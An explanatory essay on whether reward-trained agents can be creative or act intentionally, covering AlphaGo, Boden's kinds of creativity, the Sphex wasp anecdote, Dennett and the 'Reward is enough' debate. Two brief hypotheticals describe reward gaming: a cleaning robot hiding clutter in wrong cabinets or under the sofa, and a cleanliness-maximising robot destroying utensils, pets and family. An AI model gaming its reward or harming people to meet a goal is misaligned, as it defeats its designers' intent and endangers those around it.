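# Can agents trained by reward be creative or act intentionally?

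## Reward, creativity and intention: the terms of the question

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a rule written by its designers turns the result into a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program that the company DeepMind had trained partly in this way, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes at length a later interview in which David Silver of DeepMind called the 37th move of the second game a clear instance of a computer showing creativity. A sceptic would answer that the program only maximised its reward, and that speaking of invention or purpose adds nothing to that description. Two people can agree about everything that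 happened in the game and still disagree about this, because "creative", "on purpose" and "only maximised its reward" each have more than one meaning.

### How an agent learns from reward

In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, Plaat (2020) gives the example of someone who has just moved to a new neighbourhood and needs a route to the supermarket. In each state, such as being at a particular street corner, the newcomer can choose among a few actions, such as going left, right or straight on. The policy is the rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in each state. Each action leads to a new state and a reward, say 10 for reaching the supermarket and 0 for reaching any other corner. The learner is called the "agent", a technical term for whatever chooses the actions. Whether it is also an agent in the philosopher's sense is part of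 the dispute.

Training aims to raise the return, which counts all the rewards still to come and not just the next one:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the next action, r₂ the reward after the one following, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a route that reaches the shop on the third step has a return of 0.81 × 10, or 8.1, and one that takes five steps has a return of about 6.6, so training favours the shorter route. If the designer sets γ to 1, both routes have a return of 10, so training favours neither.

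For Go and chess, Plaat sets γ at 1, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every position before the end. The return is then just the result of the game. A narrow win earns the same return as a large one, and elegant or original play increases the return only if it helps to win.

A reward that arrives only at the end leaves open which of the earlier actions deserve the credit. One common method keeps an estimate V(s) of the return to expect from each state s, and corrects it after every step:

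V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

In this formula, s′ is the state the step led to, r is the reward for the step, and α is the learning rate, which controls the size of the correction. Suppose the newcomer values one corner at 5 and walks from it to a corner valued at 8, receiving no reward. With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.5, the estimate for the first corner rises to 6.1. Over many walks, the value of the supermarket spreads backwards along the streets that lead to it.

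An agent that always took the best action it knew would never find a better one, so it also has to explore. In one simple scheme, it takes the best-looking action nine times out of ten and a random action otherwise. This exploration can lead to unfamiliar behaviour. Plaat contrasts reinforcement learning, in which the agent generates its own examples by acting, with supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that already include the right answer. He argues that those answers set an upper limit on what the program can learn. Dharna and colleagues take a similar view in the wider debate over whether AI can produce new knowledge or only fill in the gaps between its training examples. They think their collection of cases shows that reward-driven programs, at least, can produce new knowledge.

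The method described so far produces something like habit. The agent learns a value for each corner, or a preferred turn at each corner, but has no map. Plaat calls this "model-free". A model-based agent also has a model, some way of working out which state each action would lead to, and can use it to compare routes before taking a step. If a street is closed, the model-free agent walks up to the barrier and may need many more trips before its old values fade, while the model-based agent removes the street from its map and recalculates. (Behaviour that looks clever until a small disturbance exposes a fixed routine is called "sphexish", after a digger wasp.) In board games the rules supply the model, because they determine what position follows from each move. AlphaGo combined the two approaches. *Insightful artificial intelligence* (Halina, 2021) describes how a neural network suggested promising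 moves from past training and a tree search then played out possible continuations, so the program could consider a move and reject it without ever having played it.

### What "creative" means

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) points out that people apply the word "creative" to products, processes and persons. People arguing about machines often switch between these uses. Most definitions start with the product. On what psychologists call the standard definition, a creative product is new and valuable. The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, adds that the idea or artefact must also be surprising.

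An idea can be new to the person who has it without being new in history. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, but it is new to the girl, and it would be odd to deny her credit for it. Boden calls this psychological creativity, and reserves the term historical creativity for ideas that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had before. The same distinction applies to programs. According to Silver, AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games, rediscovered corner sequences that people had refined over many centuries, then dropped some of them for sequences that no human player knew. The replacements were new in history as well as new to the program.

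"New to the producer" is less clear when applied to a program that has played millions of games against itself. A move that amazes the audience may be one that training has reinforced many times. The move would then have been new to the agent either at some point during training or when its search found it during the game, and the two cases may need separate arguments.

The value condition also has critics, since an ingenious method of torture seems creative but is not good. Berys Gaut, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, answers that a creative thing need only be good of its kind. Games are an unusually easy case for this test, because the rules already settle what a good move should achieve, and a reward for winning measures much the same thing. Painting has no such rules, and Boden remarks that getting a program to transform its images is relatively easy, while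 the hard part is stating our aesthetic values clearly enough.

Boden then distinguishes three kinds of creativity, each with its own kind of surprise. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as in a horse with wings or Niels Bohr's comparison of the atom to the solar system. The result is surprising because it is improbable, like an outsider winning a race. The link between the ideas must also make sense, so combining ideas at random seldom produces anything worth keeping.

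The other two kinds depend on what Boden calls a conceptual space, a structured style of thinking with its own rules, such as the sonnet, tonal harmony or a branch of chemistry. In exploratory creativity, a person finds something the space already allowed but nobody had noticed. Boden compares this to turning off the motorway and finding a village that was already on the map. Dickens, for example, described Scrooge with a string of seven adjectives, which English grammar allows any writer to do.

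Transformational creativity changes the rules that determine which ideas are possible. Arnold Schoenberg dropped the rule that a piece of music must begin and end in the same key, and Lobachevsky and other mathematicians dropped one of Euclid's axioms and arrived at non-Euclidean geometry. This is the deepest of the three kinds of surprise because the new idea was impossible under the old rules, not just unlikely.

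Whether a program that never breaks the rules of its game can transform the game's conceptual space depends on how one defines that space. Boden gives the moves of chess as an example of the possibilities that a conceptual space defines. If the rules of chess make up the space, a legal move can only explore it. But she also defines a conceptual space as any disciplined way of thinking that a social group knows and values. By that definition, the space might be the way strong players think about chess, which a legal move could transform.

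A product that passes every test may still not persuade people that a machine was creative. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, lists the usual reasons: the creativity is really the programmer's; the machine is not conscious and has no desires or values, so it cannot appreciate what it makes; art is communication between human beings. These objections concern how the product came about or what made it, not its quality. Boden calls the question whether computers could "really" be creative a philosophical one with no clear answer. She prefers to ask how creative an idea is and in which way, because she sees creativity as a matter of degree.

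### Being about something, and doing something on purpose

"Intentional" has an ordinary meaning and a technical one, and both appear in arguments about machines. The technical meaning concerns intentionality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines as the power of minds and mental states to be about things, to represent them or to stand for them. A belief about dinosaurs has intentionality, and so do hope, love and hatred. Words and pictures have it too, at least when people use them to convey something. Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern philosophy in the nineteenth century, thought it distinguished everything mental from everything physical.

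Intention is the everyday notion of acting on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) begins with three forms of it. A person may intend to go shopping tomorrow, turn left now with the intention of reaching the shop, or turn left intentionally rather than drift left while thinking of something else. Philosophers disagree about how these forms are related. On the most widely held view, an intention is a state of mind that explains the action. A rival tradition, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe, treats intending to do something as already being in the process of doing it.

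Something can have aboutness without purpose. A street map is about a town but has no goals of its own. Similarly, a game-playing network might contain a pattern of activity that stands for a threatened group of stones, but this alone would not show that the program moves in order to save them, since the pattern might trigger a fixed response. A further question is whether the aboutness belongs to the network itself or, as with the map, depends on the people who read it.

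Purpose without aboutness is much harder to make sense of. An intention to reach the shop is about the shop, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts intentions among the states that exhibit intentionality. Evidence that a program represents its situation would therefore remove one obstacle to saying that it acts on purpose, but would not be enough to show that it does.

People can also do one thing unintentionally while doing another on purpose. A snowboarder intentionally riding down a slope may leave tracks that form a pleasing pattern from the air, without having had any pattern in mind. Some philosophers deny that such a pattern is creative because they hold that creativity requires intention. Similarly, a program might play to win, in some sense strong enough to count as intention, without intending to play anything original.

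### Three senses of "reward-bounded"

The objection that an agent only maximises its reward can mean at least three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

It can be a claim about selection, that training reinforces only behaviour that raises reward. This is close to an accurate description of the method, although training also strengthens useless habits that happen to accompany success. Selection determines which behaviour survives, but not what exploration will find. We also learn little from it about how the trained agent works, since the policy can keep choosing actions after training ends, when nobody is computing a reward.

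A claim about aim goes further, holding that the agent itself pursues only reward, or only the target that the reward was meant to measure. Writers in the field often talk as if this followed from the training. Dharna and colleagues, for instance, describe maximising the reward function as the agent's explicit objective. The claim may be true of a given agent, but that depends on what the agent has learned, and an agent made up of habits might have no aims at all. Even where the claim holds, it does not obviously rule out creativity. Paul McCready said he took up human-powered flight because he needed the prize money to pay his debts, and Gaut counts his prize-winning glider among real cases of creative achievement. Matthew Kieran, another philosopher, accepts that people can create for outside rewards but reserves "exemplary" creativity for those who value creating for itself. The comparison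 with trained agents is loose, because McCready wanted the money, whereas a reward in training is a number used to adjust a policy, and whether the agent wants anything is the point at issue.

The remaining claim is that the agent cannot revise the measure of success. A program rewarded for winning at Go cannot decide that a beautiful loss would be worth more. Boden's examples include programs that evolve coloured images by randomly changing their own rules, while a person picks the most attractive results in each generation to breed the next. The results sometimes look like a transformation of the style, but the person still decides what counts as success.

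An agent can be reward-bounded in one sense but not another, as the example of a cleaning robot shows. Dharna and colleagues imagine a designer who wants a tidy house and rewards a robot for reducing visible clutter, so the robot may learn to hide things in the wrong cabinets. Suppose, going beyond their example, that two robots learn to do this and then move to a house where all the cabinets have glass doors. One starts pushing things under the sofa, out of sight. The other keeps filling the cabinets, although the clutter stays visible and hiding it there would bring no reward. Both are reward-bounded in selection, since each learned its behaviour because it raised reward, and in standard, since neither can change what counts as tidy. They differ in aim, because only the first behaves as if it is trying to reduce visible clutter, which is what the reward measured. If the second has an aim,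 it is to put things in cabinets. The robots had the same rewards and behaviour in the old house, so no record from there could distinguish them. To tell them apart, we would have to observe them in a different house or examine what each has learned internally.

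## The Sphex wasp and what Dennett argued from it

Testing what an agent has learned by moving it to unfamiliar surroundings has a famous precedent in the study of insects. In *The Machinery of the Brain*, a popular book published in 1963, the engineer Dean Wooldridge described how a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* provides for her young. She digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket with her sting, drags it in, lays her eggs beside it, closes the burrow and flies away for good. Before taking the cricket in, she leaves it at the entrance and goes inside, apparently to check the burrow. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she comes out, drags it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. If the person moves it again, she repeats the check. Wooldridge reported that this once happened forty times, and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in.

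Wooldridge thought a computer scientist would find the wasp's behavior familiar, because it resembled a set of stored subroutines that certain inputs trigger. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, a history of the anecdote, found that Wooldridge had left out half of what earlier observers saw. The story nevertheless became a standard example in cognitive science, and most people who argued from it took the endless repetition as fact.

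### From the wasp to "sphexish"

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter quoted Wooldridge in his *Scientific American* column in 1982, and later reprinted the column as "On the Seeming Paradox of Mechanizing Creativity". Hofstadter, in *Sphex*, the passage of the column about the wasp, called her behaviour a shocking revelation of the machinery beneath what looks like reflection. He named this quality "sphexishness" and its opposite "antisphexishness", and proposed that consciousness is simply antisphexishness in the highest possible degree. (He also remarked that perhaps the experimenter was the one in the rut.)

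The wasp raises a puzzle about creativity because any mechanism follows rules, and her trouble seems to be that she follows hers whatever happens. A new rule, such as "stop after three inspections", would get her out of this loop but not out of the next one. To escape loops in general, a mechanism would have to detect that it was repeating itself to no effect and change course. Letter Spirit, a program that Hofstadter (1993) later described, has something like this ability. It was meant to design a whole alphabet in a consistent style, using four interacting parts: one explores the ideas behind the letters, one draws them, one checks which letter each drawing looks like, and one evaluates the style as it develops. Hofstadter called this cycle of guesswork and evaluation "the central feedback loop of creativity". Each pass through this loop depends on what the last one produced, whereas the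 wasp's inspection is the same the fortieth time as the first.

Being sphexish is different from being foolish. Smith's *Sphexishness, Epistemic Bounds, and A Priori Psychology* describes an observer who at first finds the wasp prudent, then stupidly over-cautious, and after a few dozen repetitions stops judging her by reasons at all. Her behaviour only appeared to have reasons behind it, so there are no reasons to call bad. Smith finds the same idea in Descartes, who argued that a machine might do some things better than we do but would fail at others, and that the failures would show it was acting from the arrangement of its parts and not from understanding.

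### The fear that people are sphexish too

The philosopher Daniel Dennett first used the wasp in 1973, as an example of behaviour that one can explain mechanically without mentioning beliefs or purposes. In *Elbow Room* (1984), a book about free will, he turned the example on human beings. If a wasp can look thoughtful while running through a routine, perhaps people do the same, with routines so elaborate that nobody has noticed. Smith reconstructs the argument in five steps:

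1. To avoid being sphexish, a creature must respond to what things mean.
2. A physical system can respond only to structural or formal features of things.
3. Those features do not determine meaning.
4. Human minds are physical systems.
5. Therefore human minds cannot avoid being sphexish.

Dennett called a system that responds to meaning a "semantic engine" and one that responds only to form a "syntactic engine". He answered the fear by arguing that a syntactic engine can come close to behaving like a semantic one. In *overview of my work in philosophy* (2010), he wrote that evolution could design brains to do the right thing, from the point of view of meaning, with high reliability, but that they would still only approximate the responsiveness to meaning we take for granted when we talk about minds. People would then differ from the wasp in how rarely their routines fail.

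Smith doubts that the argument works, because "syntax" and "semantics" seem to change meaning between the premises. The form of a sentence obviously does not settle what it means, since context matters too. But the second premise uses "syntactic" to mean something like "physical", and it is much less obvious that physical facts leave meaning open. For example, smoke means fire, and physical facts seem enough to make that so.

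Smith also criticises an earlier version of the argument, from 1978, in which Dennett held that any behaviour controlled by a finite mechanism must be "tropistic", a fixed response to a trigger. A human life contains only a finite number of situations, so a finite mechanism could in principle be large enough to deal with them all. Some truths will always be out of reach of a formal system with finitely many rules, because it has only countably many expressions (they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), while there are uncountably many truths about the real numbers. But this limit makes the system sphexish only if those truths matter to how it should act.

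The argument applies to people as well as machines, because its fourth premise puts people in the same class. Anyone who used it to deny that a computer could be creative would also have to deny that Shakespeare was. Keijzer traces Dennett's uses of the wasp from 1973 to 2003 and reports none in which Dennett argued that machines cannot be creative. He contrasts mechanists such as Wooldridge and Dennett with Jean-Henri Fabre, the French naturalist who first reported the repetition. Fabre believed that God had created each species, and he used the wasp to separate instinct from mind, while the mechanists used it to suggest that human intelligence might be mechanical too. When Dennett wrote about machines as creators, he argued that some of them deserved the credit for their work.

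### Invention as generate and test

Dennett (1974) begins *Why the Law of Effect will not Go Away* with the poet Paul Valéry's remark that it takes two to invent anything. Valéry meant two roles within one inventor, one that makes up combinations and another that recognises which are worth having. The law of effect in the title is the psychologist Edward Thorndike's principle that animals repeat behaviour that succeeds and abandon behaviour that fails, which is close to the principle behind reinforcement learning. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, states the essay's thesis as the claim that every kind of adaptive improvement must ultimately depend on a process that generates candidates and tests them.

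Dennett (2001), in *In Darwin's Wake, Where Am I?*, an address to the American Philosophical Association, extended the claim to works of genius. To show how improbable such works are, he first borrowed an idea from Jorge Luis Borges and imagined a library of every possible 500-page book. With a million character spaces in each book and a hundred characters to choose from, the library holds 100 to the power of a million books, nearly all of them gibberish, so nobody could find *Hamlet* there by luck.

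*Hamlet* exists because Shakespeare wrote it, not by luck, but Shakespeare is improbable too, and his existence also needs explaining. If the explanation of every clever product is a cleverer producer, the explanation never ends. Dennett concluded that it must eventually reach processes with no cleverness in them, and that Darwin had found one. Variation produces candidates without foresight, and selection preserves the ones that happen to work. The search is extremely wasteful, but later searches can copy and reuse what it finds. Dennett called the finds that make later searches faster "cranes", and he saw the mind as a crane made of cranes. Anything that produced good designs without such a history would be what he called a "skyhook", or a miracle.

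Dennett also applied this to individual artists. Picasso claimed that he did not search but found. Dennett replied that an exhibition of his drawings, with dozens of variations on a single theme, shows that he did search, though perhaps so efficiently that it did not feel like searching. The drawings are good evidence that Picasso tried things out, but weaker evidence that he arrived at each drawing by generate and test. For that claim, Dennett relied mainly on the lack of an alternative, calling a Darwinian theory of creativity "the only solution in sight". This is a reason to prefer the theory for now, but it does not prove it.

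To decide who should get credit for a work, Dennett imagined that Dr Frankenstein builds a creature called Spakesheare, which produces a play called *Spamlet*. If Frankenstein stored the finished text in its memory, he is the author and Spakesheare is a fancy word processor. If Spakesheare also ran the text through a spell-checker, it made a tiny contribution. But suppose Frankenstein gave it only artificial memories, including evenings at the theatre and unrequited loves, and an obsessive desire to write a play. Spakesheare searches these memories for material, puts pieces together, criticises them, throws most of them away, and even evaluates its own ways of evaluating. Frankenstein could not have foreseen the result. Most of the design work happened inside Spakesheare, so the play is its own, whether Spakesheare is made of silicon or protein.

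Dennett thought that real machines had already reached this point. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, which none of its programmers could have done. One objection is that Deep Blue merely searched by brute force. Dennett answered that Kasparov's brain, as far as anyone knows, is also a huge parallel search engine, with better ways of ignoring unpromising lines. Deep Blue's designers had done much of its analysis in advance, but Kasparov too had inherited a vast amount of analysis from other players, coaches and books. Dennett also pointed out that nobody knows how Kasparov's brain finds its moves, so nobody can claim that its methods are entirely different from Deep Blue's. But the same ignorance should make us cautious about calling the brain a search engine, so this part of his case is less secure than he made it sound.

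His other example was EMI, a program by the composer David Cope that analyses the music of Bach, Mozart or Scott Joplin and writes new pieces in the same style. It had produced over a thousand compositions, some good enough to fool professors of music. Dennett held that Cope could no more claim to have composed them than Deep Blue's programmers could claim to have beaten Kasparov. At most, this argument establishes who composed the pieces. In Boden's terms, writing another piece in the style of Bach is exploratory and blending two composers' styles is combinational, and neither has to be transformational.

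Neither program learned from reward, but programs that do seem more likely to pass Dennett's test of authorship. AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequences, for example, must have come from its own training and search.

### The four kinds of creature

Dennett later arranged the ways of generating and testing into a "tower", which Godfrey-Smith describes. At the bottom are Darwinian creatures, which adapt only through mutation and natural selection over generations. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, also learn by trial and error during their lives. Popperian creatures can try out an action internally and discard it if the likely result is bad. They are named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that this ability lets our theories die in our stead. Gregorian creatures use language and other social tools to benefit from what others have discovered.

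The wasp in the story is merely Darwinian, at least when she inspects her burrow, because her routine evolved by natural selection and she cannot revise it. The newcomer who learns the way to the supermarket by habit is Skinnerian. AlphaGo fits the description of a Popperian creature because its tree search could reject a move it had never played.

Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, objects that Dennett's tower leaves out classical conditioning, one of the most widespread forms of learning, which does not work by generate and test. In classical conditioning, an animal learns that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food. The dogs did not have to try different responses to the bell and keep the one that was rewarded. Godfrey-Smith argues that even an animal unable to tell good outcomes from bad ones could learn this way. The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis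 elegans*, which has 302 neurons, is capable of classical conditioning. Researchers have reported trial-and-error learning in far fewer groups of animals, all of which also show classical conditioning. He infers that the first form of associative learning to evolve was probably not a further process of selection. The evidence is incomplete, since an animal may have an ability that nobody has tested properly, and some specialists think the two forms of learning are hard to separate in practice.

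The objection also applies to reinforcement learning. When the newcomer raises the value of one street corner because it leads to a better one, the newcomer is correcting a prediction about future reward, not choosing between rival actions, although the new value may affect later choices. Training by reward therefore includes some learning that is more like Pavlov's than Skinner's, so "keeping what works" is an incomplete description of it.

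Godfrey-Smith also thinks that Dennett sometimes makes it too easy to count as Popperian. In some passages, Dennett requires only that a creature use information from its surroundings to filter its actions before trying them. Fish meet that standard, and classical conditioning would be enough to meet it. Godfrey-Smith requires the creature to test consequences internally, by working out what would happen if it took a certain action. AlphaGo's search meets this stricter standard, using the rules of Go as its model. A network that picks a move directly, because training has made that move likely in such positions, would not meet it just by playing well.

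Above the Skinnerian level, Godfrey-Smith replaces the tower with a network of abilities that need not come in any fixed order. Suppose an animal sees the wind shake a branch and some fruit fall. It might learn to expect fruit when the wind blows, or it might shake a branch by accident and learn to repeat the action. An animal that understood causes could work out that it would get fruit by shaking the branch, without first doing so by accident. When researchers gave New Caledonian crows and two-year-old children a puzzle box based on this idea, only the children made this kind of inference. Bees can learn abstract relations such as "larger than", but may have no comparable grasp of causes. If animals can have one of these abilities without the others, we can infer little about whether a program has the rest from its skill at looking ahead in a game.

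Godfrey-Smith still agrees with Dennett that selection has a kind of overall primacy, since natural selection built the other forms of learning. His criticism leaves Dennett's account of where design ultimately comes from largely intact, but makes it harder to assume that every act of learning or invention is a small-scale version of natural selection.

### Where this leaves the charge against trained agents

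Dennett thought that genius itself is a product of natural selection and involves generate and test "all the way down". If he was right, we cannot conclude that an agent isn't creative just because training kept the behaviour that earned reward, since the same reasoning would rule out Bach. A critic who believes that human invention has some other source will not be persuaded, but then has to say what that source is.

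Dennett also allowed that an agent could be an author even if someone else gave it its goal, since Frankenstein gave Spakesheare its desire to write a play. However, Spakesheare evaluated its own standards as it worked. A Go program does this in a limited way when it learns new ways to judge a position, but it cannot revise the goal of winning. Dennett's example therefore gives some support to critics who think the deepest creativity requires freedom to revise the standard. Whether an agent has aims of its own is a separate question. Dennett approached it by asking when it is useful to treat a system as having beliefs and goals, and he called treating it this way the intentional stance.

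Dennett also rejected any sharp line between creative minds and mere mechanisms. He saw a gradual slope of mixed cases between the bee and Bach, including "copycat minds", "clever-pastiche minds" and "path-finding minds". A critic can accept this and still say that a particular program behaves much like the bee. People who make such claims often have the wasp in mind, so it matters that the usual story about the wasp is wrong.

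### What the wasps did

Fabre described the experiment in 1879, in the first volume of his *Souvenirs entomologiques*. He moved one wasp's cricket forty times without any change in her behaviour, and the other wasps he tested in that colony were just as stubborn. In another colony of the same species some distance away, a wasp seized the cricket by its antennae after two or three repetitions and dragged it straight into the burrow. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner than others. The next day, in a third place, the wasps never changed their behaviour. Fabre decided that the stubborn wasps were the normal ones and the others a gifted minority. Keijzer points out that Fabre gave no reason for this, though it suited his view that instinct is fixed.

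George and Elizabeth Peckham, American entomologists who doubted that instincts were so rigid, repeated the test around 1900 with an American species that hunts grasshoppers. On the first day their wasp went through the routine four times, and the fifth time she took the grasshopper straight in. She did the same after four removals the next day, and after seven on the last day of the experiment. H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells described Fabre's forty repetitions and the Peckhams' result in a single paragraph of *The Science of Life* (1931). Wooldridge listed that book among his references, and his version closely follows the first half of the paragraph. He left out the second half and Fabre's name, so readers who knew nothing about wasps had little chance of checking the story.

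Later studies also gave mixed results. In 1941 the Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends reported that wasps of a related genus, *Ammophila*, repeated the routine up to twenty times before breaking it. In 1959 Walter Teschner found another *Ammophila* species that never repeated it more than three or four times. Jane Brockmann published the most systematic test in 1985, using 31 wasps of the Peckhams' species and moving each wasp's prey to as many as fifteen different positions in random order. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten took the prey in before the end, five gave up looking for it, and four failed to finish for other reasons. So even wasps of the same species, tested the same way, varied in whether they behaved like Wooldridge's automaton.

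Counting repetitions can also mislead if we ignore what the repeated action is for. Some of Teschner's wasps used the trip into the burrow to turn round, so they had to learn another way of turning before they could skip it. Brockmann thought that going back in was almost certainly a useful precaution, because prey can easily get stuck when a wasp pulls it in backwards. One rigid routine also doesn't show that all of an animal's behaviour is rigid. An experimenter who watched only how wasps respond to a moved caterpillar would have missed the flexibility that Baerends found. His wasps looked after several nests at once, and a single inspection of a nest affected how much food they brought to it for the rest of that day and even on the next.

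Keijzer suggests that the story lasted partly because of its effect on listeners. Once the experimenter has complete control over the wasp, the wasp looks like a mechanism rather than an agent. Keijzer cites an experiment by Justin Barrett and Amanda Johnson in which displays that usually seemed alive to people no longer did when the viewers controlled them. If he is right, a single striking failure can change how we see an animal or a program more than the failure justifies.

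It is better to do as Brockmann did, which was to disturb the behaviour in several ways, test many individuals, and record how many changed what they did and after how long. Researchers can do the same with trained agents, which are easier to copy and retest than wasps. The answer will usually be a matter of degree. Breaking out of a loop is also weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. Baerends explained his wasps' escapes without insight, by supposing that an internal state makes several actions available and that the wasp eventually switches between them. Teschner saw something more impressive in wasp number 91, which was nesting on a steep slope where her caterpillar kept sliding away. Six times she turned round and failed to grab it quickly enough. On the seventh try she gripped it by the middle, hauled it above the entrance and held it with her legs while she turned. To find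 out whether she had understood the problem or had hit on a lucky grip, Teschner would have had to give her a different problem that the same grip could not solve.

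## Formal arguments: what a reward function settles and what it leaves open

The designer of a trained agent can read its reward function, which may be a single line of code, whereas someone watching wasps has nothing comparable to read. A sceptic suspects that the designer, in writing that line, already decided what the agent would do, so that anything clever in its behaviour really came from the designer. How much the reward function determines the agent's behaviour is partly a mathematical question, and some of it has exact answers.

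### A goal without a route

Suppose the newcomer looking for the supermarket gets a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 everywhere else, discounted by a factor of γ = 0.9 for every step. (The earlier formula had one factor fewer, but the routes rank the same either way.) The newcomer knows a ten-step route, worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. There is also a six-step route that nobody has found, worth 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. Any route that never reaches the supermarket is worth 0.

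The designer specified neither route. With three choices at every corner, there are 59,049 possible ten-step walks, and a one-line reward function ranks all of them, along with the walks of every other length. Because of this ranking, training will not reinforce a walk that misses the shop, however elegant it is, and will favour the six-step route over the old one once the agent has tried it.

The ranking also leaves much of the agent's behavior undetermined. Two different six-step routes are worth the same, so the reward gives no reason to prefer the one with the prettier street. The agent also has to discover that a six-step route exists, because the reward doesn't contain that information. Suppose the agent explores as before, with a random turn one time in ten, and finding the short route requires three turns in a row that each have a lower estimated value than another option. The chance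 of each such turn is 1 in 30, so the chance of all three is 1 in 27,000. Another agent with the same reward and a better way of exploring might find the route much sooner.

### Lovelace's objection

The best-known statement of the sceptic's suspicion is in Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

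Taken literally, this is false of the agent in the example. The designer did not know the six-step route and so did not know how to order the agent to take it. The designer could order a search and a test for success. A defender of Lovelace can answer that the route still followed from the learning rule, the reward, the layout of the streets and the random numbers that drove exploration. That is true, but it does not rule out discovery, since mathematicians discover theorems that follow from their axioms.

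Alan Turing made a similar point in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950). He wrote that machines often surprised him, and he thought that people who found this impossible were assuming that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. He admitted that his surprise often came from careless calculation, which makes it weak evidence of originality in the machine. His other reply, which does not depend on surprise, was to ask how anyone could be certain that their own original work had not simply grown out of what they were taught.

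Lovelace's objection does fit some rewards. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a designer can always write a reward that gives +1 when the agent takes the intended action and −1 otherwise. An agent trained on that reward does exactly what the designer ordered, but the designer has to know in advance which actions the agent should take. Many practical rewards guide only part of the agent's behavior. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) distinguish between using reward to define a task and using it to provide "bread crumbs" that make the task easier to learn. The more bread crumbs the designer provides, the more of the agent's solution comes from the designer.

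Even without crumbs, the designer still decided that reaching the supermarket counted as success. Turing's reply does not answer this part of the objection, which concerns the standard of success rather than the means of meeting it.

### The claim that reward is enough

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argued that reward could lead to much more than finding a shorter way to the shop. They hypothesised that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. To keep its hunger down, a squirrel needs to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them, remember the places and perhaps bluff other squirrels about where they are. Its goal is simple, but it needs all these abilities because its surroundings are complicated.

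"Reward Is Enough" gives the example of an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, or set up a company. The paper's evidence comes mostly from games. Researchers had long treated openings, shape, tactics and endgames in Go as separate problems. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that also learned chess and shogi, acquired all these skills from a reward for winning.

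Silver and colleagues recognise that a designer can write a reward for almost any chosen behaviour. They make the stronger claim that agents will develop abilities the reward does not specify. They also conjecture that powerful agents learning by trial and error would acquire such abilities in practice, but they do not guarantee how long this would take. They mention creativity only in a list of further abilities for the reader to consider. But, like Plaat, they think that learning from given examples limits what a program can achieve. For example, a large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to contain everything needed to build a nut harvester.

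*Reward is enough* describes a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness and therefore learns to handle utensils and to encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov, a researcher at JPMorgan Chase, replied in *Reward is not enough* (2022) that the robot could also destroy the utensils, the pets and the family. To prevent this, a person must supply constraints, and then much of the intelligence comes from outside the reward. This is a serious objection to giving a robot such a reward. It is a weaker objection to the hypothesis that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence, since a robot that could outwit a whole household would be very capable.

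Glukhov's argument about invention bears more directly on creativity. One way to protect a message from errors is to send it several times. Each repetition makes an error less likely but lengthens the transmission, so an optimiser can look for the best number of repetitions. Engineers use a far more efficient method, the block code, which attaches a short summary to each block of data so that the receiver can correct some errors. Glukhov calls choosing the number of repetitions an optimisation and the block code an invention, and he argues that an agent trained on a single reward could never make that invention.

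An optimiser that can change only the number of repetitions could not find block codes, but an agent that could rewrite the whole encoding procedure could in principle reach them, even if they were very hard to find. Glukhov does not show that such an agent must fail. His example resembles Boden's distinction between exploring a conceptual space and transforming it, and the answer again depends on how one defines the space.

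Glukhov also says that an intelligent agent can imagine a future that isn't in its training data, and can set its own goals. He thinks AlphaGo differs only in degree from a set of matchboxes that learns a simple game with six pawns. But AlphaGo's tree search gives it some of the foresight he requires, though not the ability to set its own goals.

Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, accused Silver and his co-authors of arguing in a circle because they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then explain intelligence by reward maximisation. He compared this to the doctor in Molière who says opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. The charge is fair where they redescribe a squirrel's skills as ways of reducing hunger. It is less fair to their conjecture, which could turn out to be false. Researchers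 could put a capable learner in a rich environment with a simple reward and find that it never gets beyond a few fixed tricks.

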